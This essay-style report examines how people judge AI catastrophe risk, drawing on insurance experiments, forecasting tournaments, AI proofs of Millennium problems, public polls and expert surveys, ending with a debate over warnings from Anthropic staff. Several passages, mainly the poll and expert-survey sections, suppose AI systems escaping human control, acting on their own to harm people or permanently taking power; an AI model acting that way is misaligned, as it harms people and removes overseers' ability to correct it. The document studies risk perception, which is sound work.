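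That experiment was about prizes, so extending it to disasters is speculative. But terrible events are usually rarer than mildly bad ones, and someone might assume that a disaster killing ten times as many people is a tenth as common. If disasters that kill 1,000 people happen once a year, that person would expect one that kills all eight billion people once in eight million years. They would then find extinction nearly incredible because it is so bad, which is the opposite of the severity effect.

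Assuming that worse outcomes are rarer is a sensible first guess about an unfamiliar danger. In gambling, larger payoffs are less likely, which Pleskac and Hertwig attribute to competition between buyers and sellers pushing bets toward a fair price. No such market makes AI catastrophes rarer in proportion to the number of people they would kill. Anyone with specific evidence about AI should therefore use it instead of the rule, and would be biased toward too low an estimate if they let the rule override it.

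### Insurance and the misleading average

The experiments so far mostly compare averages, which can be accurate even when almost everybody is wrong. *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, 1993) shows how this could happen. Participants bid real money to insure themselves against a $4 loss, and the chance of the loss ranged from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to what the insurance was worth (about $2 for a 50% chance of loss, for example) at every probability except 1%. There, the insurance was worth 4 cents, but some people bid nothing and others bid far more than 4 cents.

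McClelland and colleagues then raised the loss to $40 and kept the chance at 1%, which made the insurance worth 40 cents. The bids split in the same way, and 50 rounds of practice didn't bring the two groups together.

Suppose 100 people bid for insurance against the $40 loss. Sixty bid nothing, as though the risk were zero, and 40 bid $1, as though it were 2.5%. The average bid is 40 cents, exactly what the insurance is worth, so a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that people judge small risks well, even though none of the 100 did. If the 40 worried people bid $2 instead, the average would be 80 cents, and the researcher would conclude that people treat the risk as twice its true size, although most of them ignore it.

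The same thing could happen with AI risk. If half the public dismissed it and the other half greatly overestimated it, the average estimate might be too low, too high or about right. No single net bias would describe both groups, so a researcher would need to look at the whole spread of answers.

One explanation for the zero bids is that people ignore risks whose probability is below some threshold. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) suggests this after finding that people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. If there is such a threshold, describing the same risk over a longer period might raise its probability above it. A 1% chance of a flood each year amounts to a 26% chance of at least one in 30 years. In *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020) think that presenting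 risks this way could persuade more people to buy flood insurance, but consider it an open question whether the effect lasts.

The high bids resemble the error that Sunstein and Zeckhauser describe in reactions to frightening possibilities, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls *probability neglect*. The term fits only loosely, because losing $4 isn't frightening and average bids closely tracked probabilities above 1%. To show probability neglect directly, researchers would need the same person to bid about as much against a 1% chance of a loss as against a 10% chance.

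The bids also don't show that either group had the probability wrong. McClelland and colleagues were testing how people respond to a given risk, and a person can accept a 1% chance and still decide that it isn't worth bothering about. With AI risk, nobody can give the public an agreed figure. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes an insurance experiment with much larger stakes and very small probabilities, some exact and some vague. Many people again paid nothing, and many others paid surprisingly large amounts. When the probabilities were vague, fewer people paid nothing and the rest were willing to pay more. Uncertainty about the size of a small risk may therefore make people take more precautions against it, at least once someone has told them about it.

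## Records of forecasts about unprecedented events

Researchers running an insurance experiment can tell people how likely a loss is, but people forecasting an unprecedented event have to estimate the probability themselves. Their estimates can be checked only when the forecast date arrives. Forecasting tournaments have collected many such estimates, including some for unprecedented but harmless events, such as a computer program reaching gold-medal standard in a mathematics contest.

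Forecasts of harmless events are useful because the severity effect can't inflate them and hide a downward bias. If they still turn out too low, the cause is either incredulity toward things that have never happened or ordinary error, such as misjudging a trend. Ordinary error should produce overestimates as well as underestimates, while incredulity should produce only underestimates, with the largest for the events that sound strangest.

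### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies forecasting, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some of the 169 participants were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. Others were *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute reviewed the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

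Four of the answers concerned AI progress. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
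| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups gave their lowest figure to the Olympiad, which probably sounded the most far-fetched in 2022, so incredulity may have played a part. Incredulity can't easily explain the MMLU result, because it hardly sounds absurd that a program might do better on a multiple-choice test. Superforecasters still gave only a 7.2% chance to the score that AI reached, and they seem to have underestimated how fast scores would rise.

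The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 600,000, but the total was about 10,000. These overestimates, by factors of about 32 and 60, are hard to reconcile with a general reluctance to believe in big changes. Wishful thinking may have contributed, since most people would welcome cheap green hydrogen, but the forecasters may also have trusted companies' plans too much.

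Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate. Superforecasters did worse on AI, so they presumably did better on other topics. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose average accuracy would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

### The "no change" rule

Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing will change. Under this rule, an event that hasn't happened won't happen, and next year's price will be the same as this year's. The rule is close to a formal version of normalcy bias. Extending the current trend also did at least as well as the individual forecasters.

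The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't occur, or about quantities that change slowly. A rule can score well on such questions and still be useless as a warning. Suppose a tournament has questions about 40 startling events, two of which happen, and forecasts are graded by a common measure, the *Brier score*. It squares the gap between each forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and averages the results, so lower is better.

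| Probability given to every event | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0% ("no change") | 0.050 |
| 5% (perfectly calibrated) | 0.0475 |
| 20% | 0.070 |

Someone who says "no change" every time misses both events but still scores almost as well as a perfectly calibrated forecaster, and clearly better than someone who gives each event a 20% chance. Under the scoring method that multiplies probabilities, the same person would score zero. The "no change" rule's good score in 2025 therefore suggests that most things in the tournament stayed much as they were, which is a poor reason to apply it to AI.

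Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than expertise did. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. The institute found weak evidence that this median beat the "no change" rule, but no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

### Twenty per cent by 2030

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven famous problems. By the summer of 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. Between 18 August and 15 September that year, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of these problems.

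In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median forecasts of 277 experts were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The panel's 58 superforecasters gave similar answers. The experts disagreed widely. For 2030, a quarter of them gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less.

Many of the forecasters who gave low probabilities thought that the problems needed deep new concepts and that existing AI could only apply known techniques. One mathematician pointed out that Olympiad problems are meant for gifted school students to solve in an afternoon, whereas a mathematician can spend a whole career on a Millennium problem without solving it. Others noted that AI solved fewer than 10% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. The Clay Institute's president had said in June that AI was "very far away" from having anything serious to say about the prize problems.

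Forecasters who gave high probabilities cited the Olympiad gold medals and a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year or a year and a half.

### How one superforecaster reasoned

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, put the chance at 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, and explains his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

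Mayland began with the wording of the question. He took "solved" to mean that the Clay Institute had said so, and looked up how it decides. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a proof has to go through these steps:

1. A suitable outlet, normally a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute, publishes it.
2. At least two years pass, during which other mathematicians examine it.
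3. Mathematicians around the world generally accept it.
4. The institute decides whether it merits detailed study. If so, a committee of at least three people examines it and reports back.

To meet the 2027 deadline, somebody would have had to publish a proof by the end of 2025, and the institute would have had to approve it as soon as the two-year wait ended. Mayland's 2% for 2027 therefore reflects the rules, not doubt about AI. The wait can also be much longer, as with the Poincaré conjecture, where more than seven years passed between publication and the prize.

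Mayland then looked for a base rate. One solution since 2000 is a rate of one every 25 years, which would give about an 18% chance of another within five years. He rejected this estimate because the problems are much older than the prize, at around 100 years on average. One solution in roughly 700 problem-years would give the six remaining problems only about a 4% chance of producing a solution in five years. Both figures are for a solution by anyone, with or without AI. The panel's 20% was slightly above even the higher figure, so the typical forecaster wasn't dismissing the idea.

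Mayland also tried to correct for a bias of his own. Because the problems seemed extremely hard to him, he might wrongly assume that they would be hard for AI. Under *Moravec's paradox*, tasks that are hard for people may be easy for machines, and the reverse. He wasn't sure how much to infer from AI's scores on easier mathematics.

Hassabis's remark influenced him most. He considered whether it was hype and concluded that it deserved considerable weight. He suggested that some forecasters may never have seen the remark and that, if so, their lower estimates could have been consistent with the evidence they had.

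Finally, he did a *pre-mortem*, imagining that the forecast had failed and asking why. He thought it more likely that he was underestimating progress than overestimating it. This was a reason to raise his forecast above 40%, though he may already have adjusted for it in reaching that number.

He isn't optimistic about AI in general. He forecast that driverless cars would provide 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median expert forecast 7.3%. He expected regulation and the need to expand city by city to slow their spread.

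### What AI then proved

On 8 September 2026, a week short of a year after the survey closed, AI solved the first of the remaining problems. The problem was whether a smooth flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can develop a point where the speed becomes infinite. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proved in 88 hours that such a flow can. Another AI model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

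The agents relied heavily on a strategy that two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed over several years. The forecasters who gave low probabilities and thought a solution would need a new idea were therefore partly right, but people supplied the idea and AI did the part they had been unable to do. The panel's question required only substantial help from AI. Hassabis's forecast was off by a few months, and a rival company solved the problem before his did.

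A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, followed on 20 November. According to Yates's *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it with Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified that the proof is correct.

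The forecasting website Metaculus asked a stricter question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which required the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. The 17 people who answered gave a much later median date, December 2035.

The Clay Institute hasn't awarded a prize for either proof. It described its process as "deliberately unhurried" in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026). In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), it called the Riemann proof "a moment of enormous historic significance" but anticipated an arduous struggle to understand it. Even if a journal had published the Navier–Stokes proof on the day of the announcement, the two-year rule would prevent a prize before September 2028. If the delay matched the one for the Poincaré conjecture, the prize would come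 in 2033, and a forecast that AI would officially solve a problem by 2030 would fail.

This makes the panel's 20% hard to interpret. A forecaster could have reached 20% by giving AI a 50% chance of finding a proof in time and the Clay Institute a 40% chance of then accepting it by 2030. Many low forecasters mentioned the two-year rule. But the median expert gave 10% for 2027, which the rule makes almost impossible, so at least half of the experts can't have been applying it strictly. For them, 20% by 2030 was probably closer to a judgment about AI itself, and it looks too low in hindsight.

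We can't tell from the outcome alone whether the panel's 20% was too low given the evidence available in 2025. If the 2030 question resolves in AI's favour, that will support Mayland's 40% over the panel's 20% by a likelihood ratio of only two.

### One surprise or many?

The four AI results together might seem to establish bias, because bad luck would be a very weak explanation for them if they were independent. In that case, the superforecasters' average probabilities in the 2022 tournament, treated as one person's views, would put the chance of all four outcomes at about 1 in 32,000. The experts' averages would put it at about 1 in 500.

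But the outcomes weren't independent, because progress in language models contributed to all of them. At the other extreme, if the three test scores were certain to come true whenever the Olympiad result did, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the Olympiad result alone, which is 1 in 43 for superforecasters and 1 in 12 for experts. The right figure lies between these extremes, but nobody knows how strongly the forecasters thought the outcomes were linked. The two Millennium proofs may be part of the same surprise. A well-calibrated forecaster who makes predictions about many fields should expect to be badly wrong about one of them occasionally, and to get several related forecasts wrong when that happens.

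Repeated errors are more telling if forecasters have had time to learn from the earlier ones. In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, compared with the 1.5 hours AI had reached when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May the evaluator METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In under three weeks, AI had covered at least four-fifths of the rise that the forecasters expected by the end of the year.

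That is some evidence of a persistent tendency to underestimate AI progress, and it is harder to attribute to bad luck than the 2022 results alone. But it doesn't suggest that forecasters refuse to learn. When panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 a second time, nine months after the first, the average rose by 0.20 on a ten-level scale for experts and by 0.39 for superforecasters, who had started lower.

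Low forecasts attract much less attention when the event doesn't happen. On Metaculus, 73 people answered a question by clearthis and Caracoa, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*. Their combined forecast was 1%, and AI didn't solve one by the July 2025 deadline. A fair count would include every forecast of this kind, and forecasters look better in large counts. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that collective forecasts on about a million resolved questions and contracts generally matched how often events happened, although some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias. Forecasts about AI could therefore be badly calibrated even if forecasts are well calibrated overall.

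### Climate scientists and "least drama"

Forecasts of harmless events are not subject to the severity effect, which might cancel any incredulity when the outcome is terrible. Climate science has a long record of predictions about harm. In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue that climate scientists are biased toward less alarming forecasts, which they call "erring on the side of least drama". They cite key features of global warming that official assessments underpredicted, and discuss the loss of ozone over the Arctic and the possible collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet. They acknowledge that scientists have also overpredicted some things, but less often.

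Their explanation is that scientists value restraint, scepticism and moderation, so they hold dramatic claims to a higher standard than mild ones. This differs from incredulity. A scientist might privately think an ice sheet is quite likely to collapse but leave the collapse out of a report because the evidence isn't yet firm. The published number would then be too low, even though the scientist's own estimate wasn't.

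As with other lists of failed forecasts, the argument needs a count of all the forecasts. *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) came closer to providing one for global temperature. It compared 17 projections published since 1970 with what happened. Ten matched the observed warming, and 14 did after adjustment for differences between assumed and actual emissions and other influences. A general habit of playing down the danger should have shown up in these projections too. Least drama may therefore affect judgments about poorly understood processes, such as collapsing ice, more than the output of established models. AI catastrophe is much more like collapsing ice in this respect, but not all researchers who write about it share the climate scientists' habit of restraint.

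### From capability to catastrophe

People who underestimate what AI will be able to do may still overestimate how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that AI powerful enough to cause human extinction will exist by 2050, and a 10% chance that it causes extinction if it does exist. Together, these imply a 1% chance of extinction from such AI. If the evidence supports 40% for the first number and 10% for the second, the correct figure is 4% and their estimate is too low. But if the evidence supports 40% for the first and only 1% for the second, the correct figure is 0.4% and their estimate is too high, even though they underestimated AI progress.

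The forecasting records are relevant almost entirely to the first number. Faster progress could also change the second, for example by leaving less time to develop safeguards, but we can't infer the size of that change from a medal in mathematics.

Forecasting accuracy in the 2022 tournament gives little guidance about whose estimates of AI risk to trust. Superforecasters thought extinction from AI much less likely than AI experts did, and they also predicted AI progress less accurately. But across the tournament's participants, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks, and none was statistically significant. This is a limited test, because only 38 questions had resolved. Three months before the tournament opened, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that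 feedback about existential risk is slow and that good short-term stand-ins for it are "elusive".

In a separate project, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to look for such stand-ins together. They wanted questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Underestimating AI's capabilities could explain only part of this gap. If the sceptics had thought there was a 50% chance of sufficiently powerful AI by 2100, becoming certain of it would raise their estimate only to 0.24%, if their views on what such AI would do stayed the same.

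## What the public and experts say about AI catastrophe

Forecasting records mainly test what people think AI will be able to do. Pollsters have asked more directly whether people expect it to cause a catastrophe. Most people don't say that AI is very unlikely to destroy humanity, as we would expect them to if normalcy bias and absurdity reactions dominated public opinion.

### Fifty-three per cent

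In late October, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 US adults how likely five predictions about AI were to come true at some point.

| Prediction | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will improve but never surpass human intelligence | 22% | 39% | 39% |
| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 22% | 42% | 36% |
| AI will help solve problems like curing cancer | 15% | 45% | 40% |
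| AI will become too advanced for humans to control | 25% | 38% | 37% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 20% | 34% | 47% |

After rounding, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. Taken literally, most American adults think this will probably happen.

Their other answers are a reason not to take it literally. Only 47% expected AI's effect on humanity to be mostly negative, so at least 6% of respondents called the destruction of humanity likely without expecting a mostly negative effect. Similarly, 61% thought AI would likely never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it would likely become too intellectually advanced to control. Those figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% called both likely, although it's hard to see how both could be more likely than not.

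Many people seem to have used "somewhat likely" to mean something like "I can imagine that happening". A majority called each of the five predictions likely, hopeful or gloomy, and the destruction of humanity got the smallest majority. The question also had no "not sure" option, which 13% had chosen on the previous question, so some people with no opinion about the destruction of humanity probably had to choose an answer anyway.

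Even so, the poll is evidence that few Americans dismiss the idea outright, at least when a pollster asks about it. Someone who thinks it ridiculous would presumably answer "not likely at all", and only 14% did. Another 32% said "not very likely", which could mean a probability anywhere from 0.1% to 30%.

### After the September warnings

In September 2026, people inside AI companies made the same prediction publicly. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post, reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

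Within a week, Public First had polled 2,064 US adults for *Politico*. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% said it was "almost certain" that AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. These answers are as hard to turn into probabilities as the earlier ones, because a person who puts the risk at 5% could reasonably call it significant, given what is at stake.

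In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival. In 2023, when YouGov asked 20,810 US adults about AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth", 46% were concerned. Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially threaten" is much weaker than YouGov's, so the 27-point difference can't be read as a rise of that size. In YouGov's September 2026 polling, concern was well below 73% among both liberals and conservatives.

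It's also unclear whether the warnings changed many minds. In September, 53% of respondents told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, little changed since March. But someone could become much more worried about extinction without changing their answer to a question about daily life.

The clearest change is that liberals have become more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and 2026, the share who were concerned rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Another poll, in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. Both groups lived through the same three years of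 AI progress, though they may have read different news about it. President Trump has dismissed the warnings about extinction, which may have kept conservatives' concern down, and dislike of Trump may have pushed liberals' concern up. Party loyalty probably biases at least one group, but we can't tell which from the polls.

Some people doubt the warnings because of who gives them. In the *Politico* poll, about half of respondents thought AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they said, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. It's reasonable to wonder whether a company is advertising when it says its product is powerful enough to end the world, so this doubt isn't an absurdity reaction. Distrust can also increase concern, because people who think a company's leaders are dishonest may doubt that they will build AI safely. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust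 in AI leaders.

### What experts expect

Experts give much lower numbers for the worst outcomes. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, LEAP, the panel that had forecast the Millennium problems, estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts for two scenarios:

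| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The estimated risk by 2100 is 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. Someone who accepted these figures and thought rapid progress had a 25% chance and slow progress 75% would put the overall risk at 4% (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%).

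The experts broadly agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first.

These figures are not probabilities of existential catastrophe. The question covers disasters that kill 10% of humanity, which would leave about seven billion people alive. It also covers extinction, so extinction can't be more likely than the figures in the table. But AI could also permanently take power from humanity while killing far fewer people, and the question doesn't cover that.

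The institute's summary doesn't include estimates from superforecasters or the public for this catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe of the same size by 2100 at 2.13%, and AI experts put it at 12%. For extinction from AI by 2100, the median was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 5%. The median was 10% for a question about the same outcome happening because humans couldn't control advanced AI. Experts' answers evidently depend on a question's wording too, since losing control is only one way that AI could cause extinction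 and the narrower question should have produced the lower number.

People also give far lower estimates of very small risks when they can answer "1 in X" and see examples of rare events than when they have to give a percentage.

### A test of coherence

Nobody can check these estimates against the true probability, but we can check whether they are consistent with each other. If AI destroys humanity by 2050, it will also have killed at least 50 people by then. A person should therefore never rate the destruction of humanity by AI as more probable than AI killing at least 50 people by the same date.

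In the 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Experts put the chance at 62%, superforecasters at 70% and the general public at 35%. The experts easily pass the test, because they gave the much larger catastrophe only a 5% chance by 2050, even in the rapid scenario.

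The public's answers seem inconsistent. Taken at face value, they imply that the typical American thinks AI is more likely to kill everyone than to kill 50 people. If 35% is the public's median, as the other two figures are for their groups, at least half of the public gave the smaller disaster a chance of 35% or less. Yet 53% had told Yahoo/YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity.

But the two surveys polled different people about seven months apart, and only one set a deadline. Someone could give a 30% chance to a serious AI disaster by 2050 and a 60% chance to AI destroying humanity within a thousand years without contradicting themselves. The Yahoo/YouGov respondents also chose from verbal labels instead of giving a number. If "somewhat likely" can mean 20%, the contradiction may disappear.

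Another poll from the same weeks as the institute's survey suggests that wording is a large part of the explanation. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. That is about half the Yahoo/YouGov figure, although the sample was different too. It is also consistent with the public's 35%, since 27% of people could think extinction more likely than not while the other 73% gave even a small disaster a chance of 35% or less.

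All three groups answered the same question in the same weeks, and the public's 35% was the lowest figure. Expressed as odds, the experts' estimate is about three times the public's. Experts and superforecasters also thought that if such an event happened by 2050, there was an even chance that it would happen by 2035. Their figures therefore imply a chance of about 31% to 35% by 2035, close to the public's figure for 2050.

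If the experts are right, the public underestimates the chance of moderately bad AI disasters. This could be because such disasters are hard to picture. Forecasters most often expected them to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, which are much less vivid than the robots in films. But members of the public may know less about how power grids and computer networks fail, in which case 35% could be a reasonable estimate given the evidence they had. AI experts could also be overestimating the danger because they spend so much time thinking about AI.

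### People who expect the worst of everything

In the 2022 tournament, participants who gave AI a high chance of causing a catastrophe also tended to give high chances to unrelated dangers. This correlation could mean that they are pessimists whose estimates of AI risk depend more on temperament than on anything about AI. It would also appear if they were right and the other participants were complacent about every danger.

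Suppose Ana puts the chance of a catastrophe this century at 10% for AI and 5% for nuclear war, while Ben says 0.1% and 0.05%. Both think AI is twice as likely as nuclear war to cause a catastrophe, but Ana's estimates are 100 times Ben's. The correlation between the AI and nuclear estimates is the same whether Ana is too gloomy or Ben is too relaxed.

It would help to ask Ana and Ben about a danger that scientists understand better. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across hit the Earth less than once in a million years on average, so the chance of one hitting by 2100 is below 1 in 10,000. If Ana gave extinction by such an asteroid a chance of 1 in 1,000, her estimate would be more than ten times too high, which would be some reason to doubt her estimate for AI. The question is a weaker test of whether Ben's estimates are too low, because if he said one in a billion, he could be assuming that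 some people would almost certainly survive the impact. A question about ordinary disasters, such as the chance of an earthquake killing 10,000 people in the next decade, would be a better test of complacency.

The dangers may also overlap more than they seem to. In the 2026 survey, some experts argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it's hard to imagine one without it. Someone who expects AI to help terrorists make viruses, or to speed up decisions in a nuclear crisis, has good reason to raise their estimates for pandemics and nuclear war along with their estimate for AI. Other experts thought the main dangers unrelated to AI were substantial on their own.

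The Forecasting Research Institute's survey makes it possible to partly separate concern about AI from general pessimism. The institute took each expert's estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100 and divided the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by the chance of one from any cause. A pessimist who inflates every small risk by the same factor would end up with almost the same ratio. The median expert attributed 67% of the total risk to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. General pessimism could explain why experts consider the total risk so large, but it can't easily explain why they attribute so much of it to AI.

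### Worry about present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or stressed its benefits. They were generally much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. Reading about catastrophic risks made them more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms.

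Polls show the same preference. In a YouGov survey conducted before the September warnings, 84% of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy, while 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own.

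These preferences don't imply that people underestimate the chance of extinction. Someone who thinks AI is certain to spread misinformation and has a 5% chance of causing extinction could worry more about misinformation, since they already see it every day. The effect of the headlines is also some evidence against a strong absurdity reaction. If people had immediately rejected the idea of an AI catastrophe, the headlines shouldn't have made them more concerned. However, the experiments measured concern soon after reading and didn't measure how likely people thought a catastrophe was.

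### Belief without alarm

The Argument's poll shows that a stated belief in extinction from AI has little to do with people's political priorities. While 27% of voters said extinction from AI was likely, only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. Since 25% said extinction was likely but didn't list AI, only about 2% did both. Most of the 6% must therefore have had other reasons for listing AI, such as jobs.

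The headline's claim that these voters "don't care" is too strong, because a voter who can choose only two issues may pick the cost of living and healthcare and still care a great deal about a third. Gizmodo reported a longer ranking from before the September warnings, in which AI came 29th of 39 issues but had risen faster than any other.

SmarterArticles cites other signs of calm, some of them weak. AI wasn't among the 16 worries that Gallup measured in March 2026, but respondents couldn't choose a worry that wasn't on the list. About 300 people joined a march against AI companies in London that February, which seems few. But turnout also depends on how well a march is organised, and worried people may stay home because one more marcher would hardly change the chance of extinction.

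Americans do support action on AI when it requires little sacrifice from them. In the *Politico* poll, 48% favoured pausing development and 31% favoured continuing. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed the companies down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and want to slow development but not stop it. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% hold this view.

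People could be calm because the danger doesn't seem to affect them personally. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger will stay theoretical to voters until they see the effects in their own lives. They point out that voters oppose banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026) fits this account. In October 2025, 48.6% of 2,519 US adults considered AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% considered it that risky for the average American. Extinction would kill the average American too, so many respondents probably had other dangers in mind or thought of "society" as separate from the people in it.

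Other people may be calm because they can't think of anything useful to do. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 30% might reasonably keep saving for retirement, since they see a 70% chance of needing the money. If most of the 27% are like this, they believe what they told the pollster.

Respondents might instead have given an answer they had barely thought about. The contradictions in the Yahoo/YouGov poll make this plausible for many people. In that case, the polls exaggerate how likely people think extinction is. The probability they act on in daily life could be much lower, and might even be below what the evidence supports. A pollster could start to separate the explanations by asking the same people how likely extinction is by a given date, and then how much they would pay in tax to halve that probability.

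## Charges of bias on both sides of the AI extinction debate

People who write essays about whether AI will destroy humanity have to give reasons, and they have thought about the question for longer than a poll respondent who may have spent ten seconds on it. In the autumn of 2026, many of these essayists were replying to the same two warnings, so their reasoning is easy to compare. Much of it consists of explanations for the other side's beliefs.

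### Two warnings from Anthropic

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) reprints the September posts by Coxon and Hubinger that started the argument. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said this was not a marketing stunt, and that senior people soften their words for the press but express fear in private. If he is right, AI companies' public statements understate how worried their staff are. Hubinger agreed, gave his estimate of more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for *aligning* superintelligence, which means ensuring that AI far more capable than people pursues the goals its makers intend.

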